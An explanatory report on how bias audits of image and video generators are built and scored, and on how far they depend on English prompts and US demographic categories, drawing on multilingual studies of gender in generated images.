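# Bias audits of image and video generators beyond English and Western categories

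## What is a bias audit of an image or video generator?

An image generator is a program that produces a picture from a written request, called a prompt. A video generator produces a video in the same way. A prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" does not specify the doctor's sex, age, skin color or clothing, or the setting, but the picture has to show them. The generator fills in these details with whatever its training has made most likely. A bias audit is a structured test of how it fills them in. The auditor generates many images from fixed prompts, labels what they show and compares the results with a stated standard.

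"Bias" has a narrower meaning in these audits than in ordinary speech. *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a systematic deviation in the distribution of outcomes that favors one group over another. To show such a deviation, an auditor needs a sample large enough to rule out chance and an expected distribution to compare it with. One picture of a male doctor is therefore not evidence of bias, but 82 male doctors in 100 pictures are, provided the auditor has stated what share to expect. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey, proposes reserving the word "fairness" for the separate question of whether a deviation is acceptable.

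### From prompt to picture

Some commercial services begin with prompt revision, in which a language model rewrites, expands or translates the user's words. The new wording can add its own bias, and the user may never see it. The prompt then goes to the text encoder, which turns words into the numbers that guide the picture. One widely used encoder, CLIP, learned from images and their captions on the web, so its numbers for "doctor" reflect the images and words that appeared with "doctor" there.

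In the common diffusion design, the image model then starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by the encoded prompt, until a picture emerges. The starting noise differs on each run, so the same prompt gives different pictures. Many models remove the noise from a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then expands to full size. A video model extends the process to a series of frames that have to be consistent with one another.

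Bias can enter at any of these stages. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compared gender-neutral prompts with their feminine and masculine versions in three releases of the open model Stable Diffusion. In all three, the disparity was already present in the encoded text and carried through to the images, even though the releases used two different encoders. Later stages may also add bias. Smith and colleagues cite a case in which the prompt "engineer" produced about 10% women, although women made up 25% of the matching training images, so the model had exaggerated the skew in its data. They also argue that compression can discard fine details of faces and objects that were rare in training.

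In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) prefer the term "systems" to "models" because many components contribute to the final image, and an outsider can rarely tell which one causes a skew. An audit of a commercial service tests all of these components together.

### The five steps of an audit

An auditor chooses prompts, generates many samples, labels the people in them, chooses a reference distribution and computes a score. Decisions at each step can change the result.

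The prompts usually follow a template. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) put 20 occupations into five phrasings, including "a photo of a {occupation}" and "a headshot of a {occupation}". Other audits name no role. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) asked two commercial generators for "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", adding only "photorealistic" each time. Although these terms are near synonyms in English, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, as available in January 2026, produced 99.2% men for "a human being" and 27.5% men for "someone". An audit that used only one of the four prompts could have reported a strong male default or a clear female one, depending on the prompt.

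The auditor must also decide how many images to generate for each prompt. With 100 images, a measured share of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 9.8 percentage points in either direction; with 400 images, the margin is about 4.9. Gupta and Brown generated 100 images for each occupation and model, and Balestri generated 400 for each prompt and model. Testing more combinations usually means generating fewer images for each. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) covered 27 systems with one English template, crossing 14 demographic terms, two sexes and eight occupations. It used five images per combination, far too few to characterize any single combination, so its findings have to come from pooling. Gupta and Brown also measured how much the share of men varied between their five phrasings, and found an average standard deviation of 9.6 to 13.3 points, depending on the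 model. Much of that variation may be noise, because each phrasing had only 20 images, and the share of heads in 20 coin flips has a standard deviation of about 11 points.

Labeling is the least certain step, because a generated figure has no actual identity to check the label against. The label can only record perceived gender or race, meaning what a viewer or classifier takes the figure to be. Dong and Wang (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* that every algorithmic gender prediction is illegitimate to some degree, because it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender. They accept that gender labels can validly measure discrimination against women and femininity, where others' perception of a person matters, but not discrimination against transgender and nonbinary people. They would allow the labels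 only where no other reasonable method exists.

Many audits label images with the FairFace classifier, which was trained on a dataset of the same name. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built the dataset from 108,501 images of faces, mostly from the photo site Flickr. Three online workers judged the race, gender and age group of each face, and a label was kept if at least two agreed. The seven race groups (White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino) are based on US census categories, which may not suit other countries. On photographs from Twitter, news media and protests, the classifier matched human labels for gender in 95.7% of cases and for race in 81.5%. For race, it matched 92.8% of the labels for White faces, but only 37.6% for Southeast Asian faces and 24.7% for Latino faces.

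Those were photographs of real people. To test FairFace on synthetic faces, Friedrich and colleagues had people label 250 images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the classifier's labels matched theirs 93.2% of the time. If errors at that rate fall equally on men and women, they make a skew look smaller than it is. For example, an all-male set would be measured as about 93% male. Errors mostly in one direction are more dangerous because they can make a balanced set look skewed.

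The fourth step is to choose a reference distribution, which states the share that each group ought to have. Auditors mostly choose either equal shares or real-world statistics, and the choice can reverse the result for the same images. Women make up 22% of surgeons in the US labor statistics that Gupta and Brown used, so a generator that showed 22% women would match the workforce but fall 28 percentage points short of equality. Even a statistic from the right country needs interpretation. "Cleaner" could mean a janitor (about 29% women in the US) or a housekeeping cleaner (about 89%), and Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%. Choosing a reference distribution is even harder for a generator with users in many countries.

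### Mean absolute deviation

The fifth step turns the labels into a score. A common one is the mean absolute deviation, or MAD, which Friedrich and colleagues use in MAGBIG, their test of gender bias in nine languages:

MAD = (1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − r|

Here n is the number of prompts, pᵢ is the share of one group (say, men) in the images for prompt i, and r is that group's share in the reference distribution. The vertical bars mean absolute value, so a surplus and a shortage count equally. If a classifier labels 82 of 100 "doctor" images as male and the reference share is 50%, the deviation is |0.82 − 0.50| = 0.32. The auditor repeats this for every prompt and takes the average. With two groups and equal reference shares, MAD ranges from 0 to 0.5.

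Even a perfectly balanced generator would usually score above 0 by chance. The share of heads in 100 flips of a fair coin has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, and the average distance from 50% is about 0.8 times that, or 0.04. A score is hard to interpret without this chance level, which rises to about 0.09 with 20 images per prompt, so scores from audits of different sizes are not directly comparable. Friedrich and colleagues describe the chance line in their charts as a coin flip for each of 100 images, but they simulated it with a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives about 0.08. Their line is roughly twice as high as it should be, so scores well above it are reliable evidence of bias.

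MAD doesn't show the direction of a bias. If one prompt gives 90% men and another gives 90% women, each deviates from an even split by 0.40, so MAD is 0.40, although the images taken together are half men and half women. An average that kept the signs would be zero, which would hide the strong skew in both prompts. Friedrich and colleagues found that the signed average in their own data was almost always close to zero, so they also counted the occupations in which women were the majority. In most of the languages, women were the majority in fewer than half of the occupations, which revealed a general lean towards men.

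Balestri's figures show the same problem with real generators. The table gives the share of men for each prompt and its deviation from 50%.

| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5: men | Deviation | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image: men | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2% | 0.492 | 13.5% | 0.365 |
| a person | 63.7% | 0.137 | 1.0% | 0.490 |
| an individual | 92.0% | 0.420 | 10.2% | 0.398 |
| someone | 27.5% | 0.225 | 0.5% | 0.495 |
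| MAD | | 0.32 | | 0.44 |

Both scores are far above the chance level for 400 images, about 0.02. Readers can't tell from the scores alone that Google's Gemini model produced women almost every time while OpenAI's model mostly produced men. An auditor who publishes MAD should publish the shares next to it.

The score also has no built-in pass mark. Smith and colleagues found that most audits measure the distance to an ideal without stating how much distance is tolerable. One exception in their survey found that 8 of 43 occupations came within five points of US workforce figures.

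### Under-representation, stereotyping and erasure

Under-representation, the form of bias that MAD measures best, means that a group appears less often than the standard requires. In Gupta and Brown's audit of four Stable Diffusion versions, between 1% and 18% of the "scientist" images showed women, while women make up 48% of US scientists. The 48% figure uses a broad official category that includes psychologists, who are mostly women. But about 20% of physicists are women, which is still a higher share than any of the four models produced.

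A generator can show a group in the right numbers and still stereotype it, because stereotyping concerns how the group appears. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, asked Stable Diffusion for men of several nationalities, each "with his car". The American's car was shiny and new and the Ethiopian's was in bad condition, though the prompts didn't mention the condition of the car. Counting the men in each picture would not reveal this difference. The evidence is a few sample images, so it shows that the association occurs but not how often.

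Erasure is the complete or nearly complete absence of a group. Among Balestri's 1,600 images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the classifier labeled none as Black and none as Asian. If the true rate had been even two in a thousand, at least one such image would probably have appeared. But the finding depends on how the classifier assigns race. It labeled 96% of the Gemini figures as white, while a separate measurement of skin color found them darker on average than the GPT figures, with many in the middle of the scale. Averaged scores are also poor at detecting erasure. If the standard gives seven groups equal shares, the complete absence of one adds a deviation of only 0.14 for that group.

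### Where language and culture enter

Language and culture affect an audit through the prompt, the labels and the standard. The prompt is written in a particular language, and the English word "doctor" has no single German equivalent because German distinguishes "Doktor" from "Doktorin". The labels come from categories that a particular society drew up. If the standard is a workforce statistic, it describes one country's workforce.

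The audits that shaped the field in 2023 made all three choices in an American setting. Bianchi and colleagues (2023) used English prompts to generate 100 Stable Diffusion images for each of ten occupations. They sorted the images into two genders and three races taken from US official usage, then compared the results with US labor statistics. Of the "software developer" images, 99% were labeled white, against 56% of American software developers. The labels came from CLIP, a component of Stable Diffusion, so the figure reflects the model's own associations more than the judgment of human viewers. The study also found an American default in pictures without people. When a prompt for a front door named no place, 99% of the images were closest to the set generated for North America.

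Luccioni and colleagues audited DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion with 146 occupations from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. To avoid assigning a race or gender to each figure, as a classifier would, they generated reference images from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, sorted these into 24 clusters by visual similarity, and recorded which cluster each occupation image most resembled. However, their list of ethnicities began with the US census, and their comparison statistics were American. Women made up 20% of the gendered mentions in software-written captions of the DALL·E 2 images, but held 47% of the jobs according to the Bureau. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledged their bias towards forms of discrimination relevant to the Western world and called for extending the work to other cultures.

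## How much of current auditing is limited to English and US categories?

In 2023, Luccioni and colleagues called for work on other cultures, and researchers have since published multilingual audits and many more English ones. Three reviews count the attributes that auditors measured, such as gender or race, but not the languages of the prompts. The claim that most audits use only English is therefore a reasonable judgment rather than a measured percentage. It is easier to document that the categories are narrow.

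### What the reviews count

Smith and colleagues surveyed papers from 2022 to 2025 and recorded each paper's prompts, demographic attributes and metrics, but they do not report how many papers used each prompt language. They included only papers written in English, so even a count would have missed audits published in languages such as Chinese or Spanish, which are among the most likely to use non-English prompts. The automated audits in the survey mainly examined gender, race or skin tone, and occupation. Studies that combined attributes usually combined gender with race.

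Elsharif, Alzubaidi and Agus (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Models*, reviewed 58 studies. Although the review was about cultural bias, gender bias appeared more often than racial or ethnic bias (in 53 studies, compared with 42). They conclude that the field's benchmarks favor Western perspectives, but their abstract gives no figure for language.

A third review, *Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025), covers 27 English-language studies of culture in image generators and related models. It lists the features that researchers used as stand-ins for culture, including food in ten sources, clothing in eight, gender in six and race in five. Language appears in one, grouped with education, as a marker of culture rather than as the language of a prompt. Only two of the studies relied on evaluation by the communities shown.

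The most direct statement about language is in TU Darmstadt's press release *Text-to-image generators reproduce and magnify role stereotypes*, which announced the nine-language MAGBIG study. The university said earlier studies had generally focused only on English-language models. It had a reason to stress the new study's novelty, and the excerpted claim includes no figure.

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compares its audit with nine earlier ones. Eight of the nine used occupations in their prompts, one varied the place and none varied the surname. Six compared their results with census data. The comparison does not include prompt language.

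### Categories and classifiers

Many auditors reuse existing classifiers and inherit their categories. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) uses a gender classifier trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with two gender labels. Its race classifier was trained on FairFace, with the dataset's groups merged into four: Black, Indian, Asian, and a single group for White, Middle Eastern and Latino faces. The audit therefore would not detect a change if a generator replaced every Middle Eastern and Latino figure with a white one.

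*Ethical-Lens*, a tool for curbing harmful output from open models, uses two genders, six age groups and five races. It separates Middle Eastern and Latino figures from white ones but has no Indian category. Two audits that both report "race" can therefore classify the same picture differently.

An audit can add a language and still use the same demographic categories. *BAFIS* (2026) tested image generators with English and German prompts but still labeled the faces with FairFace and reported groups such as White, Black, Asian and Indian.

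Vision-language models, which can label a picture according to written instructions, remove part of this constraint. Mucher and colleagues gave each image to Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions to choose exactly one of five answers: White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other. They could have used any other list, but would have had to check how well the model applied it. They chose US Census categories to compare the images with US Census data. In audits of this kind, the available statistics restrict the categories more than the software does. Mucher and colleagues acknowledge that people in different parts of the world perceive and assign race differently, and present their categories as politically and socially salient groups in the United States.

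### What developers publish

Developers describe some of their own tests in system cards or model cards, documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contains an unusually detailed bias test. It compares 4o image generation, released in March 2025, with the older DALL·E 3, using prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor". OpenAI labeled gender as male or female, used the seven FairFace races and measured skin tone separately. The card does not state how many prompts there were or in which languages. These are the results for prompts that asked for one person:

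| Measure | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 86% | 79% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian together | 7% | 4% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts with more than one gender in 20 images | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts with more than one race in 20 images | 52% | 85% |

OpenAI concluded that the newer model was less biased on all of its metrics. But those metrics improve with overall variety, so they can hide changes in a particular group's share. The combined share of the three Asian categories fell from 7% to 4%, although roughly half of the world's people live in East, Southeast and South Asia.

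The variety measure in the last two rows is also easy to satisfy. A prompt that produces a man 95% of the time has a 64% chance of producing at least one woman in 20 images (1 − 0.95²⁰), and one woman is enough for the prompt to count as varied. Even so, more than half of the prompts to 4o image generation produced only one gender.

OpenAI's other main metric was Shannon entropy, which is 0 when every image falls into one category and 1 when all categories have equal shares. OpenAI said there was no single correct balance, but it aimed for higher entropy for gender, which in effect makes equal shares the target. It also acknowledged that its choices might not match any particular region's population, and said it eventually aimed to produce images better suited to the user's location.

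Another test in the card checked for unwanted variety. Its examples include "The founding fathers" and "A stereotypical Indian person", and any variation in the expected attributes counted as an error. That rule is sensible for the founders of the United States but more doubtful for India, where a classifier might label many people from the northeast as East or Southeast Asian.

OpenAI's cards for two later models contain no comparable test. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, report whether prompts designed to produce forbidden images, including sexual, violent and hateful ones, succeeded. In the September test, 1.09% of the prompts to GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst led to a forbidden image that the safeguards failed to block, against 1.64% for Images 2.0. Neither card names the languages of the prompts or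 gives figures for the gender, race or skin tone of the people shown. A generator that drew every doctor as a white man could get a perfect score on these tests, so the cards don't show whether the 79% male share from 2025 has changed.

Google's model cards describe related work in more general terms. According to Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, specialized teams separate from the developers evaluated "representation" along with content safety, but the card does not state which groups or languages they covered or what standard they applied. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, which covers a later image model, mentions "a range of evaluations and red teaming activities" (red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave).

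The "multilingual safety" score in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* measures violations of safety policy across languages. Such a test can find that a model produces a forbidden answer in another language without recording whom the model draws when a user asks for a teacher. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that output from the video generator Veo 3.1 Lite was preferred to that of Veo 3.1 Fast 54.6% of the time over 1,000 text prompts, but this measures overall preference, not which people the videos show. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, also lists the newer Nano Banana 2.1, from October 2026, and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, from November.

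### An independent test of 13 commercial models

Outside audits can supply figures on models whose developers publish few. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, tested systems from eight companies, including two versions of Wan 2.2 from the Chinese company Alibaba. Contreras works for Aymara, which makes the testing software used in the study. The software generated 75 English prompts, 25 each for professions that are stereotypically male, stereotypically female or neither. Each model received every prompt once in July or August 2025, yielding 965 images after ten refusals.

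An AI judge classified each picture only by whether it showed a man. One human rater checked 140 of the images and agreed with the judge on 135. Contreras then compared the shares of men with US and global workforce figures, which four language models had retrieved, mainly from official sources.

| Professions | Men in the images | Men in the US workforce | Men in the global workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
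| Stereotypically male | 93.0% | 81.1% | 84.5% |
| Neither | 68.3% | 49.8% | 52.8% |
| Stereotypically female | 22.5% | 17.0% | 19.7% |

Contreras concluded that the models amplify occupational stereotypes. The table supports this for male-dominated professions, but in female-dominated ones the models showed a slightly higher share of men than either workforce figure. If the models were amplifying stereotypes, that share would have been lower. A general bias towards men fits all three rows better.

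Wan 2.2 Flash showed men in 70.7% of its images and Wan 2.2 Plus in 68.0%. Across all 13 models, the share ranged from 46.7% for Runway's Gen-4 to 73.3% for Recraft V3. With 75 images per model, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 or 11 points, so these results can't distinguish the two Wan models from most of the others in the upper half of the ranking. A model with an overall share near 50% can still stereotype, because opposite skews cancel out.

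The test leaves out an obvious case for Alibaba's models, a user who writes in Chinese. Contreras also withheld the full set of prompts so that developers could not tune their models to it, but this prevents other researchers from translating the prompts and repeating the comparison in another language.

### Why the scope stays narrow

Some audits use American categories because they serve American institutions. Mucher and colleagues designed theirs for public bodies such as schools, and US law shaped the design. In 2023 the Supreme Court called racial balancing, which means adjusting representation to mirror the surrounding population, "patently unconstitutional". Mucher and colleagues argue that a public body that required an AI company to meet demographic targets might also be compelling speech, which the Constitution restricts.

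Their solution is to measure without setting a target, using details that correlate with race but do not name it. US courts and agencies already accept this kind of evidence. For example, bias against "ethnic" names can indicate discrimination in hiring, and refusing mortgages in certain neighborhoods can indicate discrimination in lending. The audit asked for images of people with particular surnames, from particular places or in particular occupations, and compared the racial mix in the images with the matching census figures. It found that Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented white people more than the other two models did. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo diverged furthest from the census overall but produced the widest range of skin tones.

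Mucher and colleagues argue that such an audit is lawful, but that does not make it legally required. The only binding audit requirement they describe is New York City's Local Law 144, which mandates yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools but does not cover image generators. A method built on US case law and census tables also does not transfer easily to a country with different laws and statistics.

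Cost is another reason. The same study generated 45,000 images, 100 for each of 150 prompts on each of three models. Mucher and colleagues chose cheaper, faster versions of the models partly to save money. Ten languages at the same sample size would require 450,000 images. An auditor with a fixed budget would have to generate fewer images per prompt and accept wider margins of error. Human judges add to the cost. *CuRe* (2025), a benchmark of cultural representation, describes large crowdsourced studies as a typical way to measure bias and notes that researchers use automatic scores to reduce the expense.

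A team also needs people who know the languages and cultures it tests. Kiden and colleagues worked with 59 people from 19 countries, and a main lesson of their workshops was that members of a culture should carry out the evaluation of that culture. They therefore built the final part of their study around their own cultures and invited other members of those cultures to check their conclusions. An English-speaking team can easily machine-translate a prompt, but it may not notice that the translation sounds odd or that the clothing in the picture belongs to a neighboring country.

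### The case for auditing in English

The best argument for English-only audits is that they control the prompt. If every generator receives the same words, the auditor can attribute differences in the images to the generators. Translation weakens that inference because a translated prompt rarely means exactly the same thing as the original, as with "doctor" and "Doktor". Contreras criticizes earlier work for giving different models different prompts, and the 13-model ranking is possible only because that study gave every model the same ones.

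The argument is weaker for comparisons between audits, whose results are not interchangeable even though they share a language. The nine earlier studies in Mucher and colleagues' comparison used from 8 to 1,016 prompts and from 6 to 10,000 images per prompt. Elsharif and colleagues also found that the field lacks standardization.

English audits can also reveal faults that affect people far from the United States. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) examined images of everyday subjects such as parks, food and weddings, generated without naming a place. For most subjects, the images were closest to those generated for the United States and Germany. Someone in Lagos who asks in English for a picture of a wedding could get the same default. This default may partly persist in other languages, since *Where Culture Fades* reports that prompts in several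 languages often produce culturally neutral or English-biased images.

Contreras's workforce figures also give limited support for using American statistics. The US and global averages differ by only about three percentage points in each group of professions. For the professions with no strong stereotype, the images differ from both averages by far more than that. But an average over 25 professions and the whole world can hide large differences in a single profession or country, and categories such as "Hispanic/Latino" have no comparable global average.

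Bias found with English prompts is a good reason to look for the same bias in other languages, but finding none in English is only weak evidence that other languages are free of it. The size of a known bias can also vary by language. In *BAFIS*, German prompts produced less gender bias than English ones in most occupational categories. Other biases may arise only when the prompt refers to another culture. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, found that hidden prompt rewriting in three commercial systems added far more cultural markers for non-Western and non-English-speaking settings than for American ones.

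## Does the language of a prompt change the gender of the people shown?

In most of the generators that researchers have tested, changing the language of a prompt changes the gender of the people shown. Friedrich and colleagues asked the open model MultiFusion for a doctor in English and in German, using the same starting noise. The two pictures were almost identical except for the figure's perceived gender. The cause is harder to establish because the languages differ in grammar, but a generator also learns from different pictures in each language and handles some languages much better than others.

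### Grammatical gender and the generic masculine

Grammatical gender is the sorting of nouns into classes such as masculine and feminine, which other words in the sentence must match. For objects the class usually means nothing: in German a train is masculine and eyeglasses are feminine. For people it often indicates whether the person is a man or a woman. The English word "doctor" applies to anyone, but German offers several forms:

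| German form | Whom it refers to |
|---|---|
| Doktorin | A woman |
| Doktor (masculine) | A man |
| Doktor (generic masculine) | A person whose gender is unknown or unspecified |
| Doktor*in (gender star) | A person of any gender |

German has no exact equivalent of "doctor". "Doktorin" excludes men, while "Doktor" can mean either a male doctor or a doctor of either sex, and readers have to infer which from context. The gender star avoids that ambiguity, but it is controversial and rare in ordinary text. A translator therefore has to specify a gender that the English word doesn't or choose an ambiguous word.

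*Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (Böckling, Marquenie and Siegert, 2025) cites studies in which readers often took the German generic masculine to mean men rather than people of any gender. An image generator is probably even more likely to link the masculine form with men, because it learns from captions, which usually describe a particular person. A German writer captioning a photograph of a woman would normally write "Doktorin", so the pictures captioned "Doktor" are likely to show mostly men.

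### How MAGBIG compares nine languages

Friedrich and colleagues designed MAGBIG to separate such effects from translation errors, and published its final form in July 2025. It covers 150 occupations and 20 adjectives in nine languages. Arabic, French, German, Italian and Spanish have gendered nouns for people. English and Japanese have only gendered pronouns, and Korean and Chinese are classed as having no grammatical gender.

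The adjective prompts ask for the face of, for example, "an ambitious person". The occupation prompts come in four types:

| Type | Example for "accountant" | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "an accountant"; in German the generic masculine, "Buchhalter" | All nine |
| Indirect | "a person who manages finances for others as a profession" | All nine |
| Feminine | "Buchhalterin" | The five with gendered nouns |
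| Gender star | "Buchhalter*in" | German |

The published total of 3,630 prompts matches the first three types plus the adjectives; the 150 gender-star prompts would bring it to 3,780. Friedrich and colleagues generated 100 images per prompt with each of five open models (MultiFusion, AltDiffusion, MuLan, CogView4 and Lumina-Image 2.0), more than 1.8 million images by their count. That count includes every prompt for every model, although MultiFusion could not produce enough faces from Korean or Chinese prompts.

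The researchers translated the English prompts with open-source software, which tends to vary its phrasing. To keep the wording consistent, they found the opening words that recurred in at least a third of the translations and forced the software to begin every prompt with them. They then used a grammar parser and a word-matching tool to check that each occupation had become a masculine noun. If it had not, as could happen with "maid", the software produced 100 alternatives and kept the most probable masculine one. For the feminine set, they put "female" before the English job title before translating it.

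One native speaker per language then reviewed every prompt and corrected about 10% of them. Most errors came from ambiguous words. For example, the software had translated "groundskeeper" as "Hausmeister", which is closer to "janitor", instead of "Platzwart". The study dropped Russian because the reviewers found the translations unsatisfactory. The procedure makes the wording consistent, but a single reviewer can't show whether other speakers would find it natural. Forcing a masculine form on a word like "maid" can also produce a title that few people would use.

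### Bias in every language, without a grammatical pattern

Friedrich and colleagues labeled the faces with FairFace and used MAD to measure how far the gender split was from even. All five models scored well above the chance level in every language they were built to handle. AltDiffusion was less biased than the other models on occupation prompts, and adjective prompts produced less bias than occupation prompts.

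The size of the bias varied by language but did not track grammatical gender. Korean and Chinese prompts, which contain no masculine or feminine forms, also produced strong bias. French and Spanish both have masculine and feminine job titles, yet switching MultiFusion from French to Spanish increased the bias substantially. If grammatical gender were the main cause, the five languages with gendered nouns should have had the highest bias scores, and similar languages should have had similar scores.

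Feminine prompts, which named women explicitly, produced almost only female-looking faces, even for occupations stereotypically held by men. The English phrase "female firefighter" had the same effect. The models can therefore draw women in these jobs, and the skew arises when the prompt leaves gender open.

### Neutral wording as a remedy

The indirect prompts test whether users can avoid the bias by leaving out the job title. On average these prompts lowered the bias, most in French and in AltDiffusion, but never to chance level. The change was not statistically significant for English or Spanish in MultiFusion, or for Chinese in AltDiffusion.

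The indirect prompts do more than remove the masculine noun, so the improvement may not come from that alone. In German, French, Italian and Spanish, the word for "person" is grammatically feminine, so the prompt switches from masculine to feminine grammar. The indirect prompts also replace a familiar title with a description of an activity. Replacing the title seems to matter on its own, because AltDiffusion's scores also changed significantly in English, Japanese and Korean, which had no masculine title to remove.

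A small English test suggests the same. For *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), a dataset of generated images, researchers prompted Midjourney for images of people in 67 occupations without specifying gender. Men appeared in 82.1% of the images when the prompt named the occupation and in 65.7% when it described the role instead. The researchers used only one image per occupation and wording, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

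Images generated from indirect prompts had lower CLIPScores, which measure how well an image matches a text, when scored against the direct prompt. The median number of attempts needed to produce 100 images with a visible face also rose, from 109 to 122 for MultiFusion and from 100 to 105 for Lumina. This is probably because describing an activity produces a picture of someone at work instead of a close portrait. Such a picture is a problem for a user who wants a portrait, but it would suit many other purposes.

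Images from German prompts with the gender star scored slightly lower for bias than those from direct or indirect prompts, and matched the job title slightly better than those from indirect prompts. However, the star mostly changed the people shown from men to women, and rarely the reverse, so women were the majority in more occupations.

Friedrich and colleagues trace this to tokenization, the step in which the text encoder splits words into pieces. The encoder splits "Juristin" (a female lawyer) into the stem "Jurist" and the feminine ending "in". It splits "Jurist\*in" into the same two pieces with a star between them. The star is rare in the training text, so the model has learned little about it and responds mainly to the feminine ending. As a result, the model processes a form meant to include everyone much like the word for a woman. The spelling may add to the effect. For the other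 common German word for doctor, the prompts used "Ärzt\*in", which has the umlaut of the feminine "Ärztin" rather than the plain vowel of the masculine "Arzt".

A lower MAD can therefore hide a reversal in the bias. If a masculine title produces 80% men and the starred form produces 25%, the deviation from an even split falls from 0.30 to 0.25, but the images have gone from mostly men to mostly women.

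Another German convention, the pair form, names both sexes, as in "Geologen und Geologinnen" (male and female geologists). Böckling and colleagues compared it with the generic masculine and English in DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1. They asked for groups of people in 50 scientific and technical occupations and 20 social and educational ones, and counted the people by hand. The table gives the share of women:

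| Model and occupations | Generic masculine | English | Pair form |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, technical | 28% | 28% | 37% |
| DALL-E 3, social | 47% | 53% | 46% |
| FLUX.1, technical | 17% | 26% | 47% |
| FLUX.1, social | 40% | 64% | 69% |

In FLUX.1, generic masculine prompts produced a smaller share of women than English prompts for the same occupations, by 9 percentage points in technical jobs and 24 in social ones. The pair form raised the share of women by almost 30 points in both groups, which brought technical jobs close to an even split but moved social jobs further from it. Like the gender star, the pair form seems to raise the share of women across occupations rather than balance each one.

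DALL-E 3 responded much less to the German wording. It rewrites prompts before generating images and, according to *BAFIS*, translates German ones into English, which may remove the grammatical difference. The study is also small, with only one image per prompt. People in the same group picture are not independent, so the statistical tests overstate how certain the differences are.

### When a low bias score means a misunderstood prompt

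Some of the lowest MAD scores in MAGBIG came from languages on which the generator was not deliberately trained. MultiFusion officially supports English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, but it also produced pictures from Arabic and Japanese prompts. AltDiffusion did the same with German. In all these cases MAD was close to the chance level, which would normally indicate a fair model.

When asked for a pilot in Japanese or Arabic, MultiFusion produced images that had little to do with pilots. The images matched the prompts much less closely than in the supported languages, and some prompts took thousands of attempts to yield 100 faces. The model had failed to connect the word with the occupation, so it could not apply the stereotype either, and any gender balance among the faces did not mean that it was drawing male and female pilots in equal numbers.

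A failure of this kind lowers MAD only if the model's default faces are fairly mixed by gender. If a model produced 80% men whatever the prompt, each occupation would deviate by 0.30 and MAD would be high. So the more general sign of this failure is that the share of men hardly changes between occupations such as nurse and mechanic.

Discarding pictures without faces makes it harder to see how often a model fails to produce one. An auditor may need thousands of attempts to collect 100 usable portraits, yet the resulting score looks like any other. Friedrich and colleagues therefore recorded the number of attempts and dropped a language if five occupations each needed more than 1,000. Without such a record, an audit could rank a model as fairest in the language where it least often produces a usable portrait.

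A low CLIPScore can reveal that a generator misinterpreted a prompt, but only if the scoring model can process the prompt's language. In *BAFIS*, images made from German prompts scored higher against the English versions of those prompts than against the German originals, so part of the low German score came from the scoring model. Scoring every image against the English version of its prompt avoids some of that error.

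### GRAMVIS: nouns that contradict the stereotype

MAGBIG compares whole languages, so its results mix the effects of grammar with those of training data and the quality of language support. In *Beyond Content*, Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate grammar with GRAMVIS, a set of 200 nouns whose grammatical gender contradicts the stereotype. For instance, the French "sentinelle" (guard) is feminine, although people associate guards with men, and the German "Wildfang" (tomboy) is masculine, although it describes a girl.

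The set has 40 nouns each in French, German, Italian, Russian and Spanish. Language models generated most of the candidates, which the researchers checked in dictionaries. They kept a noun if at least three of five annotators agreed that its stereotypical gender contradicted its grammatical gender. They put each noun into four sentence templates and used its English and Chinese translations for comparison. In April 2025 they generated 28,800 images with DALL-E 3, Ideogram v3 and Flux 1.1 Pro. Three vision-language models labeled each figure, and a label counted if at least two models gave it.

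Masculine nouns raised the share of men by an average of 51 percentage points compared with English prompts, and the increase was significant in all 15 combinations of language and model. Feminine nouns raised the share of women by only 3 points. The English baseline for women is 28% in the abstract but averages about 35% in the detailed results, which fits the 3-point rise to 38%.

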